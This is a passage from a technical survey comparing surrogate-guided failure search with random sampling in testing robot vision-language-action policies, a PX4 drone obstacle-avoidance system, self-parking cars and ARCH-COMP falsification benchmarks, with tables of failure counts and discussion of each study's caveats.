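Kanwal and colleagues ran the most direct comparison on current robot policies. They tested four vision-language-action models in the simulator SimplerEnv and ran each search ten times, with 200 scenes per run. In each scene, the arm had to pick up an object (a can, bottle, eggplant, carrot, apple, spoon or sponge) placed at a given position and orientation. They chose this task because the models had done best on it in earlier studies, which should make failures harder to find. The 200 scenes include those run before the failure predictor had any data.

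The comparison includes both algorithms from the previous section. The *sorted* algorithm runs the most distant candidate predicted to fail. The *weighted* algorithm adds the predicted chance of failure to the distance and draws some candidates from near known failures. The predictor is either a decision tree with at most eight levels or a random forest of 150 trees, and it is retrained after every rollout. Kanwal and colleagues also tested distance alone and a simpler combination of distance with a decision tree.

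The table shows the median percentage of scenes that failed. The last two rows compare the best search for each model with the ceiling.

| Method | EO-1 | GR00T-N1.6 | π0 | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 36.7 | 35.6 | 54.0 | 95.3 |
| Distance only | 38.0 | 36.5 | 55.5 | 95.7 |
| Distance with a decision tree | 56.6 | 64.8 | 68.8 | 96.5 |
| Sorted, decision tree | 52.7 | 62.8 | 65.1 | 96.8 |
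| Sorted, random forest | 60.0 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 97.0 |
| Weighted, random forest | 59.6 | 62.8 | 73.7 | 97.5 |
| Gain of the best search | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.02 |
| Ceiling | 2.7 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.05 |

On GR00T-N1.6, the best search found about 131 failures in 200 scenes, compared with 71 for random sampling. On OpenVLA, the best search found few additional failures because hardly any of that model's rollouts pass even under random sampling. The proportional drop in passing rollouts compared with random sampling was similar across the four models, at 37% on EO-1, 46% on GR00T-N1.6, 43% on π0 and 47% on OpenVLA.

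Picking the best of four learned methods for each model inflates the result only slightly, because even the weakest of the four had gains of 1.4 on EO-1, 1.8 on GR00T-N1.6 and 1.2 on π0. The advantage over random sampling appeared early, within the first 50 scenes.

Almost all of the increase in failure rate came from the failure predictor. Choosing scenes by distance alone raised the failure rate by 0.4 to 1.5 percentage points. On the three stronger models, the median of ten such searches varies by about 1.3 points by chance, so these differences could easily be noise. The study did not test the predictor without distance, so it is unclear whether distance helps once a predictor is available.

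Kanwal and colleagues ran each scene once and didn't rerun the failures to confirm them, although the models' behavior varies randomly between runs. Some of the failing scenes may therefore have failed by chance. Chance can't explain the higher totals, though, because no predictor could raise the failure rate of a model that failed equally often in every scene. The gains show that failures depend on the object and where it lies.

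The evidence that surrogate search finds more varied failures is weaker. Trajectory coverage under failure, the share of positions that failing runs reach, was higher than with random sampling by only 1.4 percentage points on EO-1, 4.8 on GR00T-N1.6, 5.3 on π0 and 6.9 on OpenVLA. On GR00T-N1.6, the larger number of failures could explain nearly the whole increase. The 71 failures from random sampling covered 78.2% of the positions, and all 200 random rollouts, including the passes, covered about 86%. If coverage grows with the logarithm of the number of runs, 131 random runs would cover 82.8%. The best search's 131 failures covered 83.0%, which is about the same.

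The choice of object probably explains part of the gain too. Once a search has learned that the arm usually drops the spoon, it can find more failures by choosing the spoon again. On GR00T-N1.6, the sorted algorithm with a random forest had the highest failure rate but found failures for only 84.8% of the objects, compared with 95.7% for random sampling. The weighted algorithm's failure rate was 2.5 percentage points lower on this model, but it found failures for 97.1% of the objects.

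### Fewer trials on a real arm

Liao and colleagues provide the best evidence from physical trials, but they measured how accurately a surrogate predicts performance, not how many failures a search finds. They fine-tuned π0 for three tasks on a UR5e arm: picking up a blue block, setting a cup upright, and taking the lid off a pot before putting a green block inside. Each scene combined one of 121 object positions, one of three table heights and one of three camera viewpoints. They ran every scene except those the arm couldn't reach or where objects overlapped, which left 804 trials for each of the first two tasks and 723 for the third. At about a minute each, the 2,331 trials took roughly 39 hours.

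An operator graded every trial by how far the robot got in the task. On the cup scale, for example, complete failure scored 0, touching the rim scored 1.5, and a cup standing upright scored 3.

Because Liao and colleagues had recorded every result, they could replay many searches without using the robot again. Each replay had 100 trials, the first 30 chosen at random. They tried six pairings of a surrogate with an acquisition function. The surrogates were Gaussian processes, deep ensembles and the kind of network Anwar and colleagues use. The random baseline also had a surrogate, a Gaussian process fitted to randomly chosen trials. This makes it stronger than a plain average, because it can also predict results for untested scenes.

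Active selection typically needed 20 to 40 fewer trials than random sampling to reach the random baseline's lowest prediction error, which saves 20 to 40 minutes per task on a real arm. On a second measure, which also scores the accuracy of the surrogate's uncertainty estimates, the saving was 50 to 65 trials. Results also varied less between replays with active selection, which matters to a laboratory that will run its evaluation only once.

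Liao and colleagues still call random sampling a strong baseline, and some conditions of the comparison favoured the surrogate. The space had only three factors, which made it easy to learn, and the replays gave each scene one fixed score. The best pairing overall was a deep ensemble with the BALD score, not a Gaussian process.

In the complete records, performance depended most on the object's position, somewhat less on the camera and least on the table's height, although the unfamiliar height differed from the trained ones by only an inch. Changing the camera and the height together lowered the score by about the sum of the drops from changing each alone, which matches the assumption behind an additive kernel.

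More accurate predictions don't necessarily lead to finding more failures, as the earlier milk-pouring example showed for the BALD score. A researcher could test whether they do here by replaying a failure-seeking rule and random selection on the same 2,331 results, counting every incomplete task as a failure, and comparing how many failures each method finds in 100 trials. The full records would also give the exact base failure rate, which determines the ceiling on any improvement over random selection.

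Liao and colleagues found that collecting extra demonstrations for retraining in the worst-scoring scenes helped no more than collecting them in other scenes. In some scenes, performance dropped despite the extra training.

### A drone among obstacles

*Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (Shrinah, Bennett and Eder, 2026) tested PX4-Avoidance, a vision-based system that steers a drone around obstacles. Each scenario places two box-shaped obstacles, each described by five numbers, along a planned flight. A test is *critical* if the drone comes within 1.5 m of an obstacle, whether or not it collides.

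The surrogate is a small neural network that predicts the drone's smallest clearance. Shrinah and colleagues trained it on one straight reference flight and reused it for other missions:

1. Pick the leg of the new mission with the most room for obstacles, then rotate and shift it onto the reference flight.
2. Generate random obstacle pairs and keep those with the smallest predicted clearance. Repeat this 100 times.
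3. For another 100 rounds, swap in new pairs that make the set more varied, as long as their predicted clearance is below 1.5 m.
4. Move the chosen obstacles back into the new mission and simulate them.

Surrogate search found 375 critical tests in 900 simulations over three missions, or 42%. The generator that produced the training data found 265 in 2,716 simulations, or 9.8%. The surrogate search's rate was therefore 4.3 times the generator's, out of a possible 10.2 times if every test had been critical. The generator balances categories such as obstacle size and the width of the gap between obstacles, so it isn't plain random sampling. Shrinah and colleagues expect that purely random placement would find far fewer critical tests.

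The fourfold gain is uncertain for two reasons. The generator's rate was measured on the reference flight, while the search ran on three other missions. The 900 simulations also exclude the 2,716 used to train the network. Training and search together found 640 critical tests in 3,616 simulations, 1.8 times the roughly 353 that the generator alone would have found at its usual rate. The gain would rise back towards 4.3 if the same network were used for many more missions.

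One entry in the 2025 edition of a drone-testing competition was a pseudo-random generator. The next table compares its results with those of the surrogate search on the same missions, with 100 simulations per mission for each. The prediction error is the root mean square error of the network's predicted clearance, which was 0.50 m on the reference flight.

| Mission | Prediction error | Critical tests submitted, surrogate | Critical tests submitted, pseudo-random |
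|---|---|---|---|
| CS2 | 1.35 m | 40 | 31 |
| CS4 | 0.71 m | 59 | 66 |
| CS5 | 1.46 m | 47 | 17 |
| Total | | 146 | 114 |

By this count, the gain is only 1.3, and the pseudo-random generator was ahead on CS4. The difference is larger after the scoring procedure confirms failures by simulating up to 20 tests per mission three times each and averaging the clearance. It confirmed 58 of 60 tests from the surrogate search, compared with 24 of at most 57 from the pseudo-random generator. The surrogate search had already simulated its tests once, so its high confirmation rate reflects repeatable results as well as good predictions.

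The network's errors are large compared with the 1.5 m limit. Shrinah and colleagues attribute them to missions that cross the obstacle area more than once, because the network learned from a flight with a single crossing. The search still did better than the pseudo-random generator on CS2 and CS5, where the errors were largest. This suggests that the search needs only a rough ranking of obstacle layouts.

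The search also produced little variety in the drone's behaviour. Under the 2026 competition rules, the search's obstacle layouts were the most varied on all three missions, but its flight paths ranked third for variety on CS2 and fourth on the other two. Small obstacles in many different places may push the drone off course in much the same way.

### Replications and competition results

Few researchers repeat a comparison on a second system, but Nejati and colleagues did. Their method uses a decision tree to find regions of the scenario space with many severe failures, then runs an evolutionary search inside those regions until the tree is due for refitting. The original study tested a car that should brake for a pedestrian. The replication tested a self-parking car with a pedestrian who steps out from behind an obstacle, and it varied the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the moment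 when the pedestrian starts to move.

With equal running time, the original study reported 731 distinct failures with the decision tree and 411 without it, or 1.8 times as many with the tree. The replication reported 1,733 and 639, or 2.7 times as many. A five-hour search has time for only about 1,000 simulations of the parking car, so the replication's figures are presumably totals over the ten repetitions, which would mean about 173 failures per search with the tree and 64 without it.

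The result on a second system was in the same direction, but both ratios measure the gain over an evolutionary search, not over random sampling. The counting rule also inflates the totals, because it treats two failures as distinct if any input differs at all. A pedestrian who starts a hundredth of a second later creates a new failure. This rule most favors searches that concentrate on failing regions. In the original study, the decision tree also spread the solutions more evenly, but the replication did not find that advantage.

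Nejati and colleagues' second replication covers ARIsTEO, a tool that learns an approximate model of the system, searches that model and checks each predicted failure on the original. They compared its results from 2020 to 2022 in ARCH, a yearly competition where research groups run their falsification tools on shared control benchmarks. ARIsTEO could run up to 300 simulations per attempt, with 50 attempts per requirement in 2020 and 2021 and 10 in 2022.

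Most results stayed stable from year to year. Several changed completely once the team corrected or altered the set-up:

| Requirement | What changed | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line of cars, CC4 | reversed subtraction corrected, longer simulation | 50 of 50 attempts, 1 simulation each | 0 of 50 |
| Neural controller, NNx | wrong input range corrected | 50 of 50 attempts, 1 simulation each | 0 of 10 |
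| Fuel control, AFC33 | wrong range, then wrong order of inputs corrected | 50 of 50 attempts, 1 to 25 simulations on average | 0 of 10 |
| Steam condenser | more control points, shorter simulation | 50 of 50 attempts, 1 simulation each | 0 of 50 |

If all 50 attempts find a failure on the first simulation, a tester should therefore check the requirement before crediting the search, although the failure can be genuine. On the wind-turbine requirements, ARIsTEO needed an average of between 1.0 and 1.4 simulations with the prescribed input format. It has to simulate the original system before it can learn a surrogate, so the surrogate could contribute almost nothing on these requirements. For one of the transmission requirements, ARIsTEO found no violation in any of the three years. These results include no random baseline, so they show which benchmarks are easy or hard for ARIsTEO, but not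 how much its surrogate helps compared with random sampling.

The competition is still running, and *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules, settings, benchmark models and results of the latest falsification round. All the tools get the same budget and requirements, but a team can still make a mistake when entering a requirement into its tool, as the ARIsTEO results show.

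### The results side by side

The table also includes three comparisons from earlier sections. Failure counts are per search unless the table gives a number of attempts. The figure of 88 critical tests for random sampling on the drone is calculated from the 9.8% rate, and the base failure rates for the two aircraft tests are rough estimates from the random searches.

| System | Scenario parameters | Base failure rate | Budget | Random sampling | Surrogate search | What counts |
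|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Kanwal and colleagues | object, position, orientation | 95.3% | 200 rollouts | 191 | 195 | every failure |
| π0, same study | same | 54.0% | 200 rollouts | 108 | 147 | every failure |
| EO-1, same study | same | 36.7% | 200 rollouts | 73 | 120 | every failure |
| GR00T-N1.6, same study | same | 35.6% | 200 rollouts | 71 | 131 | every failure |
| Drone, Shrinah and colleagues | 10 | 9.8% on the reference flight | 900 rollouts in total, plus 2,716 for training | 88 | 375 | clearance below 1.5 m |
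| Parking policy, Xu and colleagues | 24 | 1.4% | 50 rollouts, plus a training log | 0.5 | 14.5 | failures not in the log |
| F-16 starting at 2,338 ft, Pedrielli and colleagues | 3 | 0.007% | 5,000 rollouts | 15 of 50 attempts | 35 of 50 attempts | at least one failure |
| Aircraft avoiding the ground, Ramezani and colleagues | 3 | 0.005% | 1,000 rollouts | 1 of 20 attempts (with corners) | 5 of 20 (standard), 14 of 20 (TuRBO) | at least one failure |
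| Self-parking car, Nejati and colleagues | 3 | – | 5 hours, probably ten searches | 639 (evolutionary search) | 1,733 | any difference in inputs |
| Real arm, Liao and colleagues | 4 | – | 100 trials | 100 trials | 60 to 80 trials | trials to reach equal prediction error |

The largest gain in failures per rollout, a factor of 29, comes from the parking policy, where failures are rare and a log of 5,099 episodes was already available. The gain is a factor of 21 when measured against the 0.7 failures expected from the base failure rate, well below the maximum possible of 71. Where the base failure rate is between a third and a half, the gains are between 1.4 and 1.8.

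Rare failures make a large gain over random sampling possible but don't guarantee one. In both aircraft tests, the largest possible gain is more than 10,000-fold. On the F-16, succeeding in 70% of attempts instead of 30% means finding failures about 3.4 times as fast. On the other aircraft test, the baseline used about 27 times as many simulations per failure as TuRBO and about 5 times as many as standard Bayesian optimization. These two estimates are rough because the baseline succeeded only once on that test.

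On some systems from earlier sections, surrogate search did about as well as simple sampling or worse. TuRBO did worse than the baseline on Ramezani and colleagues' engine-speed requirement, and a single Gaussian process found fewer failures than random sampling on Ghosh and colleagues' Mountain Car. On Shahrooei and colleagues' pole-balancing task, high-fidelity Bayesian optimization and random sampling reached almost the same lowest margin.

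Only the two aircraft rows show results from using Bayesian optimization to find failures, with a Gaussian process that guides the choice of rollouts and is updated with the results. The Part-X method behind the F-16 result also divides the space into boxes. Kanwal and colleagues retrain their predictor after every rollout, but their scores don't use its uncertainty. The networks for the drone and the parking policy are never trained on the search's own rollouts. ARIsTEO and the decision-tree method update their models during the search, but use them to guide other kinds of search. Liao and colleagues run a complete Bayesian optimization loop, but for a goal other than finding failures.

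None of these comparisons uses Bayesian optimization to find failures of a vision-language-action model. On GR00T-N1.6, it could find at most about 1.5 times as many failures as the random forest with the same 200 scenes, because 65.3% of the random forest's rollouts already fail.
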